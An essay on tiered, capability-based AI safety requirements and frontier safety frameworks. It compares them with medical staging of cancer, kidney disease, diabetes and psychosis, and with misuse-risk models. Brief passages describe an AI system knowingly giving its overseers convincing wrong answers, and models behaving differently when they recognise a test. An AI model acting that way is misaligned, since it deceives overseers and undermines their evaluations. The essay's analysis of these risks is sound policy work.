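# Tiered, stage-based safety requirements for AI capability levels

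## What graded safety requirements are

Graded safety requirements are rules that group AI systems into several levels by capability and place more duties on developers at each higher level. A company may adopt them as its own policy, or a government may write them into law. Either could instead use a simpler rule with a single threshold and impose duties only for systems above it.

Governments have drawn single lines of this kind. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal about who should have access to powerful models, cites two, both based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting line at 10²⁶. These lines are easy to apply because developers can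 calculate the totals. But an operation count is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and a single line sorts models into only two groups.

Suppose a rule-maker is assessing whether three models could help people make biological weapons. The first only plays chess. The second is a chatbot that can guide a science graduate through parts of growing a dangerous pathogen, but it gets enough steps wrong that nearly everyone who relied on it would still fail. The third can replace the experienced virologist such a project would otherwise need, because it can work out why a culture died and what to try next, and it will do this for anyone.

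If the rule-maker draws only one line, the chatbot has to be treated like either the chess program or the virologist's replacement. If the line is below the chatbot, the chatbot carries the same duties as the virologist's replacement. Duties strict enough for the more dangerous model, such as defences against professional thieves and filters on every conversation, make the chatbot's developer pay for protection that the chatbot hardly warrants. Mild duties leave the dangerous model badly protected. If the line is above the chatbot, its developer has no duties, not even to test whether the next version has become more dangerous. A second line solves this by giving the chatbot its own set of duties. The chess program's developer does nothing, the chatbot's developer runs tests and takes basic precautions, and the third model's developer takes much stronger precautions or does not release it.

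The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the safety policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, contains much the same argument for applying the strictest safeguards to the riskiest models while preserving flexibility for lower-risk systems. This approach requires defining more thresholds and running more tests, and each added threshold creates another opportunity for error.

Real scales are also more complicated than three imagined models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes Microsoft's four grades for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model is "low" if it gives out only public information, and "medium" if it gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known weapon. It is "high" if it meaningfully helps such an expert with a novel weapon, or a person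 of middling skill with a known one. It is "critical" if it meaningfully helps an expert with a highly dangerous novel weapon, or significantly lowers the barriers to a known weapon for a low-skilled person. The grade therefore depends on both the person's skill and the weapon's novelty. The virologist's replacement would probably be "critical". The chatbot doesn't clearly fit any grade, because Microsoft's wording covers a science graduate only if the help is "meaningful", and slight help only if the recipient is already an expert.

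### Capability, propensity, hazard and risk

A capability is something a system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, includes in its definition how competently the system does it and under what conditions. Conditions matter because a model with good tools and careful instructions will do more than the same model given a bare question. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a system can do, and testers who do too little of it will underrate the system.

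*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, from its capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks and could produce the best allocation, but tends not to because it favours one gender or age group when it hands out responsibility.

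The two also behave differently as quantities. For capability, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance of success on a task is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance climbs as ability passes difficulty. More ability never hurts. For propensity they multiply two such curves that face opposite ways, so that success peaks inside a band and falls away on both sides. Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15), and a system can miss it by being too timid or too reckless.

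This makes capability easier than propensity to divide into ascending levels. The point has limits, since the band concerns success at a task and not safety. A rule-maker would want any system's tendency to deceive its own developers to be as low as possible. Propensity also still matters when requirements are graded by capability because, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note, risk comes from the combination of enough capability and certain propensities.

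A hazard is something that could cause harm. Risk is how likely a harm is, combined with how bad it would be. The model that can replace a virologist poses little risk on a disconnected machine in a locked room. If its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are posted online, the risk is large because anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The hazard is the same in both cases. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), makes a related distinction between actual harms, which it calls "AI incidents", and potential ones, which it calls "AI hazards".

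A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk. For example, developers filter conversations for misuse, limit who gets access, monitor use, protect the weights from theft and train models to refuse dangerous requests. A system's unmitigated risk is the risk it would pose without safeguards, and its residual risk is what remains once they are working. To show that the residual risk is acceptable, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

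Many definitions of dangerous capability depend on uplift, which is how much a system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic compared full access to a model with the online resources available in 2023, for an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend. OpenAI, in the framework that METR quotes, compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Because these baselines differ, two companies could test the same model with equal care and report different uplift.

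### Levels and tiers

A capability level is a grade of what an AI system can do, in general or in one domain such as biology or cyberattack. How reliably a chatbot follows instructions, for example, is part of its level. A requirement tier is the set of safeguards and procedures, such as a lock on the server room, that a rule-maker demands from the developer of a system at that level. A threshold separates each level from the next, and new requirements apply when a system crosses it.

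The first schemes did not use separate terms for safety measures and the models that require them. Anthropic (2023) used "AI Safety Level", or ASL, for both, and acknowledged this in a footnote. "ASL-3" primarily meant a set of safety measures, but people would also speak of "an ASL-3 model", meaning one whose capabilities called for those measures. The looser use caught on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, presented the levels as a way of classifying systems.

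Using one label for both a model's capability and the safety measures it requires makes some ordinary events hard to describe. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that a model that at first merited ASL-3 measures might later drop to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attack improved. The model would be just as capable as before, but the label would not show that only the requirements on its developer had changed.

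OpenAI's first framework, which METR quoted in an earlier edition of its comparison, scored risk as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below. Because this second score combined capability with safeguards, someone who saw only that score could not tell whether a "medium" model was weak or was strong but had good filters.

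In October 2024, Anthropic separated its definitions of model abilities from its safeguards. From then on, "ASL" referred only to groups of safeguards. A "Capability Threshold" marked when the company had to upgrade its protections, and the "Required Safeguards" set the standard it then had to meet. This let Anthropic require different safeguards for different abilities. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make weapons of mass destruction, the company required both its stricter deployment rules and its stricter security. If a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, it required at least the stricter security. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

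Other documents use these terms differently. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatories define "systemic risk tiers" by what models can do, so these tiers are capability levels. Bengio and colleagues define a "risk threshold" as a limit between acceptable and unacceptable risk. This differs from a capability threshold because good safeguards can keep the risk from a very capable system acceptable.

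### How the idea entered AI policy

Anthropic published the AI Safety Levels on 19 September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, Anthropic said that the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR, had first suggested such a policy, and that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one. To explain why the policy was needed, it described an imaginary car industry in which any new car model might develop a dangerous new ability, such as a rocket boost. Manufacturers would want to check each model for unexpected abilities and decide beforehand how to respond.

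Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as offering bioweapons information too unreliable to be of practical use, and Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at this level. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show a low level of ability to act and replicate on its own. The company left ASL-4 and above undefined because those levels would describe systems nobody had yet built. It promised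 to define each level before training models at the level below.

Those definitions no longer apply. Anthropic changed the policy in October 2024, then replaced it in February 2026 with what it called a "comprehensive rewrite" (Anthropic, 2026), which had reached version 3.3 by May. The policy still follows the general design from 2023, which is to name dangerous abilities in advance, test for them, and tie a set of safeguards to each.

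Governments took up the design quickly. In October 2023 the British government issued guidance on "responsible capability scaling", which *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, describes as setting progressively higher levels of risk with progressively stricter responses. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the pledge covered thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and included a promise not to develop or deploy a system at all if the company could not keep risks below them. When that paper appeared, eight of the twenty companies had still not published a framework.

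A developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards is usually called a frontier safety framework. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. The number of grades varies. Meta has three (release with precautions, do not release, stop development), while Amazon has one critical threshold in each domain, so its framework is close to a single line rather than a set of grades.

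Doctors have long used a similar practice, sorting patients by how far a disease has progressed and matching the treatment to the stage. Anyone who designs or judges a graded scheme for AI can ask what medical staging teaches about where to draw lines and how to tie a response to each. They can also ask where the comparison breaks down, since an AI system has an ability that could lead to harm, not a disease that progresses.

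## How staging works in medicine

To be useful, a disease stage should group patients who share a prognosis, or likely course of illness, that differs from the prognosis of patients in the next stage. Two doctors who examine the same patient should choose the same stage, and patients in different stages should benefit from different treatments.

A classification can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. For example, any clerk could sort cancer patients by age without error, and the oldest group would probably die soonest, but surgeons would still not know whom to operate on.

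### Cancer

For most solid tumours, doctors use a system called TNM, short for tumour, nodes and metastasis. Under T they record how large the original tumour is or, in an organ with a wall such as the colon, how deeply it has grown. Under N they record whether the cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes, the small glands that filter fluid draining from the tissue. Under M they record whether it has spread to distant organs. A published table then converts each combination of the three into a stage from I to IV. In colon cancer the stages look roughly like this:

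| Stage | What doctors find | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| I | The tumour has not grown past the muscle layer of the bowel wall, and the nodes are clear | Surgery |
| II | The tumour has grown past the muscle layer, but the nodes are clear | Surgery, plus chemotherapy for some higher-risk patients |
| III | The cancer has reached nearby nodes | Surgery, then chemotherapy |
| IV | The cancer has reached distant organs | Mainly drugs, with surgery for some patients |

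US registries report survival for three broader groups. After allowing for deaths from other causes, about nine in ten people survive for five years if doctors find the cancer while it is still inside the bowel wall. About seven in ten do if it has reached nearby tissue or lymph nodes, and fewer than one in six if it has reached distant organs. Each group includes both 40-year-olds and 85-year-olds. *Cancer Survival Rates Are Misleading*, an essay that uses similar percentages for a hypothetical cancer, warns against reading them as an individual patient's chances.

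Colon cancer staging meets the criteria fairly well, since both survival and treatment change from stage to stage. Its weak point is reliability, because one cancerous lymph node is enough to move a patient from stage II to stage III. The stage therefore depends partly on how many nodes the surgeon removes and how carefully the pathologist examines them.

### Chronic kidney disease

TNM reduces three findings to a single number. Kidney specialists once graded chronic kidney disease in five stages by filtration rate, which is how much blood the kidneys clean each minute. *Nephrology for the people*, a presidential address to Japanese kidney specialists, reports that critics found this classification too simple. After a 2009 conference in London, the guideline organisation KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes) adopted a two-way grid.

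The grid's other measurement is albuminuria, the amount of the blood protein albumin that leaks into the urine. Healthy kidneys keep nearly all albumin in the blood. Laboratories report albuminuria in milligrams of albumin per gram of creatinine, a waste product, to correct for how dilute the urine is. They report filtration in millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size. The ratings below follow *Significant association between elevated urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio and increased risk of acute coronary syndrome*, a study that used the grid to sort patients.

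| Filtration rate | Albumin below 30 | Albumin 30 to 300 | Albumin above 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | Low risk | Moderate | High |
| 45 to 59 | Moderate | High | Very high |
| 30 to 44 | High | Very high | Very high |
| Below 30 | Very high | Very high | Very high |

Filtration alone was not enough because it can rank patients' risk in the wrong order, as KDIGO (2024) figures for people aged 65 and over show. Compared with people who have a filtration rate of 90 to 104 and albumin below 10, those with filtration of 45 to 59 and equally low albumin are 3.7 times as likely to reach kidney failure that requires dialysis or a transplant. People with better filtration, 60 to 89, but albumin of 300 or more are 19 times as likely as the same comparison group.

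That doctor would also miss many people. In the German population survey behind *Increased albuminuria is highly prevalent in the general population*, 11.8% of participants had at least one abnormal result, and most of them had raised albumin without reduced filtration.

These multiples are relative risks, and a large multiple of a tiny risk can still be small. Levin, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Executive summary of the KDIGO 2024 Clinical Practice Guideline*, note that a person's absolute risk also depends on age, sex and other factors. They still reject a separate definition of the disease for older people, arguing that doctors don't adjust the definitions of diabetes or high blood pressure for age either.

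Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease only if an abnormality has lasted more than three months, because a single low filtration reading could come from a recent, temporary injury to the kidneys. They can confirm the duration with old test results, signs of scarring, or repeat tests. Starting treatment can require less evidence than confirming a stage. Levin and colleagues advise doctors to consider it at the first abnormal result if other signs already make chronic disease likely.

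The grid also informs referrals to specialists. An Austrian consensus document, *Consensus paper for the standardized laboratory diagnostics of chronic kidney disease (CKD)*, recommends standard comments for laboratory reports. One advises referral to a kidney specialist if filtration is below 30, if albumin is 300 or more, or if filtration is 30 to 44 and albumin is at least 30. These criteria differ slightly from the grid's risk ratings. The grid rates both good filtration with very high albumin and filtration of 30 to 44 with normal albumin as high risk, but only the first combination triggers the comment.

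The Austrian document adds a second route, a formula that estimates each patient's chance of kidney failure. A 5% chance within five years is enough for the referral comment. A 40% chance within two years calls for an immediate hospital appointment, unless something suggests a sudden, reversible cause. Broad categories are easy to apply, but the formula can distinguish between patients in the same cell.

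### Type 1 diabetes

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the insulin-producing beta cells in the pancreas. Doctors usually diagnose it when symptoms such as thirst and weight loss appear, by which time the patient needs insulin. *Staging Presymptomatic Type 1 Diabetes* (Insel, Dunne et al., 2015) proposed stages that begin before symptoms appear, and several diabetes organisations endorsed them.

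A person enters stage 1 of type 1 diabetes with two or more kinds of islet autoantibody, which are antibodies against the body's own insulin-producing tissue. Blood sugar is still normal. In stage 2, blood sugar is abnormal but there are no symptoms. Stage 3 begins with symptoms. Among children at genetic risk who reach stage 1, about 44% have symptoms within five years and 70% within ten. In stage 2, the five-year figure is about 75%. Most people who carry the genetic risk never become ill, but the lifetime risk approaches 100% in both stage 1 and stage 2, so Insel and colleagues could classify stage 1 as the disease itself.

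Insel and colleagues had evidence for requiring two antibodies from research that followed high-risk children from birth. Within 15 years of the first antibody appearing, symptoms developed in 12.7% of children with one kind, 61.6% of those with two and 79.1% of those with three. The risk rises most between one and two. The evidence for the start of stage 2 is less clear, because blood sugar rises gradually and studies have used different cut-offs for an abnormal fasting level, some 100 milligrams per decilitre and others 110.

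Staging people who feel well makes more sense if doctors can do something for them. In *An Anti-CD3 Antibody, Teplizumab, in Relatives at Risk for Type 1 Diabetes*, Herold, Bundy and colleagues (2019) tested a drug that alters the immune cells thought to kill beta cells. They recruited relatives of people with type 1 diabetes who were at least eight years old and had both the antibodies and abnormal blood sugar, which put them in stage 2. The researchers planned to enroll 144 participants, but recruitment was slow, so they lowered the target to at least 71. That was enough to detect a 60% reduction in risk, rather than the 50% originally planned.

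Researchers randomly assigned 76 people, most of them children, to a 14-day course of infusions of either teplizumab (44 people) or a placebo (32 people). Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who received which. The median time to a diabetes diagnosis was 48.4 months with teplizumab and 24.4 months with placebo, a delay of two years. During follow-up, doctors diagnosed diabetes in 43% of the teplizumab group and 72% of the placebo group. The rate of diagnosis with teplizumab was 0.41 times the rate with placebo, but the trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.78.

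Most of the benefit came early. In the first year, 3 of the 44 people on teplizumab developed diabetes, compared with 14 of the 32 on placebo. About a third of the treated group had a rash, and most had a temporary fall in white blood cells. In a later analysis, which was no longer blinded, the delay was 32 months. *Considerations for the clinical use of teplizumab in stage 2 Type 1 diabetes* reports that half of the treated group stayed free of the disease for more than five years, compared with 22% of the placebo group.

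US regulators approved teplizumab in 2022. *Safety and pharmacokinetics of teplizumab in children less than 8 years of age with stage 2 type 1 diabetes* reports that the drug is now approved in the United States and seven other countries for people aged eight and over in stage 2. Regulators have not approved it for stage 3, where larger trials are still under way, so access depends on the patient's stage. But Herold and colleagues could not show that stage 2 is the best time to give the drug, because they had no comparison groups in stages 1 or 3.

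The trial also suggests how uncertain a stage can be for one person. After a 2014 rule change, eight children joined based on a single abnormal glucose test. On a second test, the day treatment began, six had normal results and two had results in the diabetic range, so none got a stage 2 result twice in a row. The researchers had allowed single tests because children progressed at similar rates with or without a confirming test, which suggests the stage was still useful for predicting what would happen to a group.

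### Psychiatry

Psychiatrists stage illness mainly by symptoms, past episodes and how well a person copes with daily life, because they have no blood test like the one for islet autoantibodies. In 2006 the Australian psychiatrist Patrick McGorry and colleagues proposed a staging model that covers psychotic disorders, such as schizophrenia, and severe mood disorders.

Stage 0 covers people at raised risk who have no symptoms. People in stage 1 have symptoms that fall short of a full disorder, either mild and vague (1a) or more marked (1b). Stage 2 is the first full episode. Stage 3 covers people who recover only partly (3a), relapse once (3b) or relapse repeatedly (3c), and stage 4 is severe illness without remission. *Toward Precision Psychiatry in Bipolar Disorder*, a review of staging models, notes that McGorry and colleagues did not expect every patient to pass through every stage.

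Their rule is that patients in earlier stages should get safer and simpler treatment. Someone in stage 1 might get information, family support and talking therapy. Antipsychotic drugs, which can cause weight gain and movement problems, become standard at the first psychotic episode. Clozapine, which can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, is for patients other drugs haven't helped. Treatments are ordered this way because many people with early symptoms will never develop the full illness, and would suffer any side effects for no benefit. *Correlates of severity in a clinical staging model of schizophrenia* adds that early treatments should also be acceptable to patients and affordable.

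Researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports the stages. On the favourable side, *The progress in the field of clinical staging for mental disorders*, a systematic review, found that the stages could be distinguished in nearly every paper it covered. Patients in later stages had more severe illness, different symptoms and more trouble with thinking and memory. *Is it possible to stage schizophrenia?* describes a study of 258 patients on acute wards, in which those in higher stages had had more psychotic episodes and functioned less well. In a follow-up study, clinicians who took a training course reached acceptable agreement on patients' stages, but agreed poorly on some of the underlying judgements, including patients' social support and level of functioning.

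Some of this evidence is close to circular. Psychiatrists put people in stage 4 because their illness is severe and persistent, so they would be expected to be more impaired. The ward study also included nobody in stages 0 or 1, where the rule about safer treatment matters most. A study that followed 770 outpatients with schizophrenia is a better test. Most patients were in the same stage a year later, but the larger improvements were in the more severe stages, which fits poorly with the model's assumption that early treatment achieves the most.

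The sceptical case is stronger on treatment. The review that found the stages distinct also found only ten publications in which treatment followed a staging model, and none that directly examined whether staging was clinically useful. The review suggests that psychiatrists have not agreed on which model to use. There was little data of any kind outside psychotic and bipolar disorders. So there is reasonable evidence that psychiatrists can tell mild illness from severe illness, but almost none that patients do better when their doctors choose treatment by stage.

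### Stage migration

Even a good staging system can produce misleading statistics when doctors get better at finding disease. In *The Will Rogers phenomenon* (1985), Feinstein, Sosin and Wells compared lung cancer patients who started treatment in 1977 with patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in the later group, overall and within each of the three main TNM stages. Treatment appeared to have improved for everyone.

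The later patients had also had new kinds of scan, which revealed small metastases that earlier doctors would have missed. The example below shows how this changes the averages, using the number of years that seven imaginary patients live after diagnosis. One patient, who lives five years, has a metastasis that only the newer scans can detect.

| | Early stage | Late stage | All seven patients |
|---|---|---|---|
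| Older scan | 10, 9, 8, 5 (average 8) | 3, 2, 1 (average 2) | Average 5.4 |
| Newer scan | 10, 9, 8 (average 9) | 5, 3, 2, 1 (average 2.75) | Average 5.4 |

Reclassifying a patient from an early stage to a late one can raise average survival in both stages without anyone living longer. This happens when the patient's prognosis is worse than the early-stage average but better than the late-stage average. The effect is called the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American humorist's joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

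Moving patients between stages cannot change the average for everyone, so it does not explain why overall survival rose in the real study. Feinstein and colleagues attributed that rise to a "zero-time shift". If a scan finds a cancer six months sooner, the patient appears to survive six months longer, because the count starts from an earlier date. When they sorted both groups again by symptoms, which new scanners cannot alter, the two groups had similar survival.

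Using old methods more carefully can have the same effect as using new scanners. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* criticises the use of lymph node examination to judge the quality of lung cancer surgery. A hospital that examines more nodes will find more hidden cancer and move the affected patients to a later stage. Its survival figures will then improve in every stage, even if its surgery is no better than anyone else's. The paper recommends looking at survival across all patients, which moving patients between stages can't distort.

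That check can also show that stage migration is not the whole explanation. Among 3,592 people with colorectal cancer in *Will Rogers revisited*, survival rose with the number of nodes examined, both within stages and in the whole group. Migration alone could not raise survival in the whole group, so something else must have contributed. Perhaps the hospitals that searched more thoroughly for nodes also gave better care.

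Experts can cause migration themselves by changing the stage definitions. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* applied the old and new editions of TNM to the same British patients. The new edition moved 11.9% of them to a different stage and changed the survival rates for stages I and II, though the patients themselves had not changed. It was still better than the old edition because it predicted survival more accurately. But anyone comparing stage I survival before and after the change would first have to restage the earlier patients under the new rules.

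### Overdiagnosis

Stage migration misleads people who read statistics, but overdiagnosis harms patients directly. Overdiagnosis means finding a real disease that would never have caused trouble, and it usually leads to unnecessary treatment.

The best-known case is thyroid cancer in South Korea. The national cancer screening programme that the government launched in 1999 did not cover thyroid cancer, but cheap ultrasound scans became common, and many people with no symptoms had their necks examined. Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*, studied the medical records of 5,796 patients from across the country. Between 1999 and 2008, yearly diagnoses rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people, and tumours smaller than 20 millimetres made up 94.4% of the increase. The median tumour size fell from 18 to 8 millimetres.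 Deaths from the disease stayed roughly stable, although treatment had not improved much.

Most of these patients had surgery. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) quotes an analysis of insurance claims from more than 15,000 Koreans who had thyroid operations. Eleven per cent developed hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that upsets the body's calcium levels, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Most people who have the surgery also need thyroid hormone for the rest of their lives.

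Staging did not protect these patients. "Regional" cancers, which have reached nearby tissue or lymph nodes, made up 61.6% of the increase, although one might expect nearly all the extra cases to be "localised", meaning still inside the thyroid, if screening were only finding harmless tumours. Screening found 38 times as many regional cancers in 2008 as in 1999, yet cancers that had spread to distant organs hardly increased. Park and colleagues concluded that some thyroid tumours reach the lymph nodes but never make the person ill. Doctors had taken the stage, which recorded how far a tumour had spread, as a sign of how dangerous it was.

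Not everyone accepts that overdiagnosis explains the worldwide rise in thyroid cancer. Park and colleagues cite American and Australian studies that also found increases in large or advanced tumours, which better detection would not fully explain. It is harder to make this argument for South Korea, where the increase was so concentrated in small tumours.

Later events support the overdiagnosis account, with one complication. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer in South Korea* recounts that some Korean doctors publicly objected to the screening in 2014, and that the number of operations then fell steeply. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, found that diagnoses dropped from 91.9 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 50.6 in 2015.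 But the death rate among patients rose, from 0.76 deaths per 1,000 patients per year for those diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. Kim and colleagues worried that doctors might now be overlooking dangerous cancers.

In *Clarifying the misinterpretation of case-fatality rate as mortality in thyroid cancer studies*, Jung, Park and Kang (2025) replied that the death rate among patients rose because doctors stopped diagnosing so many harmless tumours, which left a larger share of patients with serious ones. Patients from 2018 had also been followed for less time, and the risk of death is highest soon after diagnosis. In the whole population, thyroid cancer killed 376 people in 2012 and 372 in 2018, while new cases fell from about 44,800 to 29,100.

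Jung and colleagues have the stronger argument, since the number of deaths in the whole population does not depend on how many people are diagnosed. Kim and colleagues have a partial answer. Many of the people who died in 2018 had been diagnosed years earlier, so cancers that doctors missed after 2014 might not yet have shown up in the national figures.

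## When the hazard is not a condition the system already has

Every patient in the Korean thyroid studies had a tumour, even if many of the tumours would never have made anyone ill. By contrast, an AI model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus may have nothing wrong with it. That ability does harm only if a person misuses it or the model itself acts badly.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates these two routes by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who asks a model to help attack a power grid. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving its overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong. The comparison with disease is weakest for misuse.

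### From capability to risk

For misuse, the harm to expect in an average year is

attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from each success

A model's capability raises the middle term, the chance of success, and its developer's safeguards lower it. To use invented figures, suppose criminals try to extort money from hospitals by locking their computers, and each success costs the hospital $5 million.

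| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 100 | 2% | $10 million |
| Model without safeguards | 100 | 10% | $50 million |
| Same model with safeguards | 100 | 4% | $20 million |
| Same model and safeguards, twice as many attempts | 200 | 4% | $40 million |

The model is at the same capability level in the last three rows, but the expected damage ranges from $20 million to $50 million.

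*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies the same breakdown to novices who try to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. It adds one refinement, which is that the chance of success depends on how long a person keeps trying. Let a be the expected number of attempts, D the expected damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of the time t that people put in, and p(t) the chance of success after that much time. The risk is then

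a × D × ∫ f(t) p(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries, from those who give up in a day to those who persist for months. An analyst finds the uplift from a safeguarded model by calculating the risk with the model and subtracting the risk without any AI. Safeguards reduce the risk in this calculation by slowing attackers down. A novice who needs an afternoon to get each question past the filters will get fewer answers before giving up.

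The safety case assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, so capability affects only one term. That is probably too simple. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, each with four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage, and all four factors contributed to the increase. These results come from estimates by cybersecurity experts and by language models playing the part of experts, and the paper advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Still, making a crime easier very likely attracts more criminals.

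Capability directly affects the chance that an attack succeeds and indirectly affects the other factors. Those factors also depend on things that no test of a model can measure, such as how many people want to attack hospitals and how good the hospitals' backups are.

Some industries limit risk directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation rule that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk.

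They have a reasonable excuse. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and tend to produce a very broad range, not a clear line. The experts who worked with Murray and colleagues disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of the damage than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But developers can at least test a model's capability before they release it, which they cannot do for the number of attackers.

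Murray and colleagues argue that a company that never estimates the risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are sufficient.

Measuring uplift doesn't fully solve this, because developers use different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues note that some compare a model only with their own previous one or with a competitor's. If each new model added 10% to the risk posed by the one before, every release would pass a test that allowed small increases, but after ten releases the risk would be 2.6 times the original level.

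### What else changes without a disease

Doctors know what many diseases do when untreated because they have observed it. The type 1 diabetes stages, for example, draw on studies that followed children from birth. No comparable study has measured how often AI models at a given capability level lead to a catastrophe, and nobody could responsibly run one. Shah and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make those safeguards necessary.

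A capability level therefore can't pass the main test of a medical stage, which is whether it predicts what happens next. Even for lesser harms, according to Ziosi and colleagues, researchers struggle to connect test results to real-world events, partly because real tasks have vaguer goals than tests do and partly because most tests study one model in isolation. A year without a disaster also proves little, because the model may have been less dangerous than its level implied, the safeguards may have worked, or no competent attacker may have tried. Cybercrime is a partial exception, because attacks are common enough to be counted.

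When a developer releases a dangerous model, it also keeps the revenue while other people suffer any resulting attack. A patient, by contrast, suffers both the disease and the side effects of treatment, and can weigh one against the other. Contagious disease is a closer medical comparison, and many countries allow officials to isolate contagious patients against their wishes. A patient's consent carries less weight when other people bear the risk, and so does a developer's judgement that its own model is safe enough.

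A tumour may grow if left alone, but a model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them. Users may find better ways to prompt a finished model or connect it to better tools, so its effective capability can rise after release. A more powerful successor, however, exists only if a company chooses to train one. Rule-makers can therefore attach requirements to the decision to train a model as well as to the finished product.

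Companies can also skip levels. A colon cancer first found at stage IV has usually grown through the earlier stages unseen, but a new AI model may be two levels above its predecessor with no model ever built in between. In that case, nobody will have tried out the safeguards for the middle level. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will rise without large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Capabilities could still rise quickly under that assumption. If AI systems take over much of AI research, developers could have very little time at each level even if they don't skip any.

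Surgeons can sometimes cure a cancer by removing it, but developers have no dependable way to remove a dangerous capability from a model. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this had "remained elusive technically", and that removal might damage useful abilities too. Most safeguards leave the capability in place and make it harder to reach. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing. Like insulin, safeguards work only for as long as someone keeps them up.

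The definition of a capability level can depend on the safeguards in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a definition from Anthropic under which a capability threshold marks a meaningful rise in risk "if the model remains under the existing set of safeguards". On that definition, a company with better safeguards could reasonably set the threshold higher. A tumour's stage, by contrast, does not depend on what treatment the hospital can offer. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas examining a tumour does not change its size.

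### Treating people who are not yet ill

Some patients are more like the capable model, because doctors act on what might happen to them rather than on a disease they already have. Psychiatrists use "clinical high risk" for people, mostly young, who have weak or brief psychotic symptoms, such as suspecting that strangers are watching them but still doubting it. Psychiatrists say that a person who later develops a full psychotic illness has "converted".

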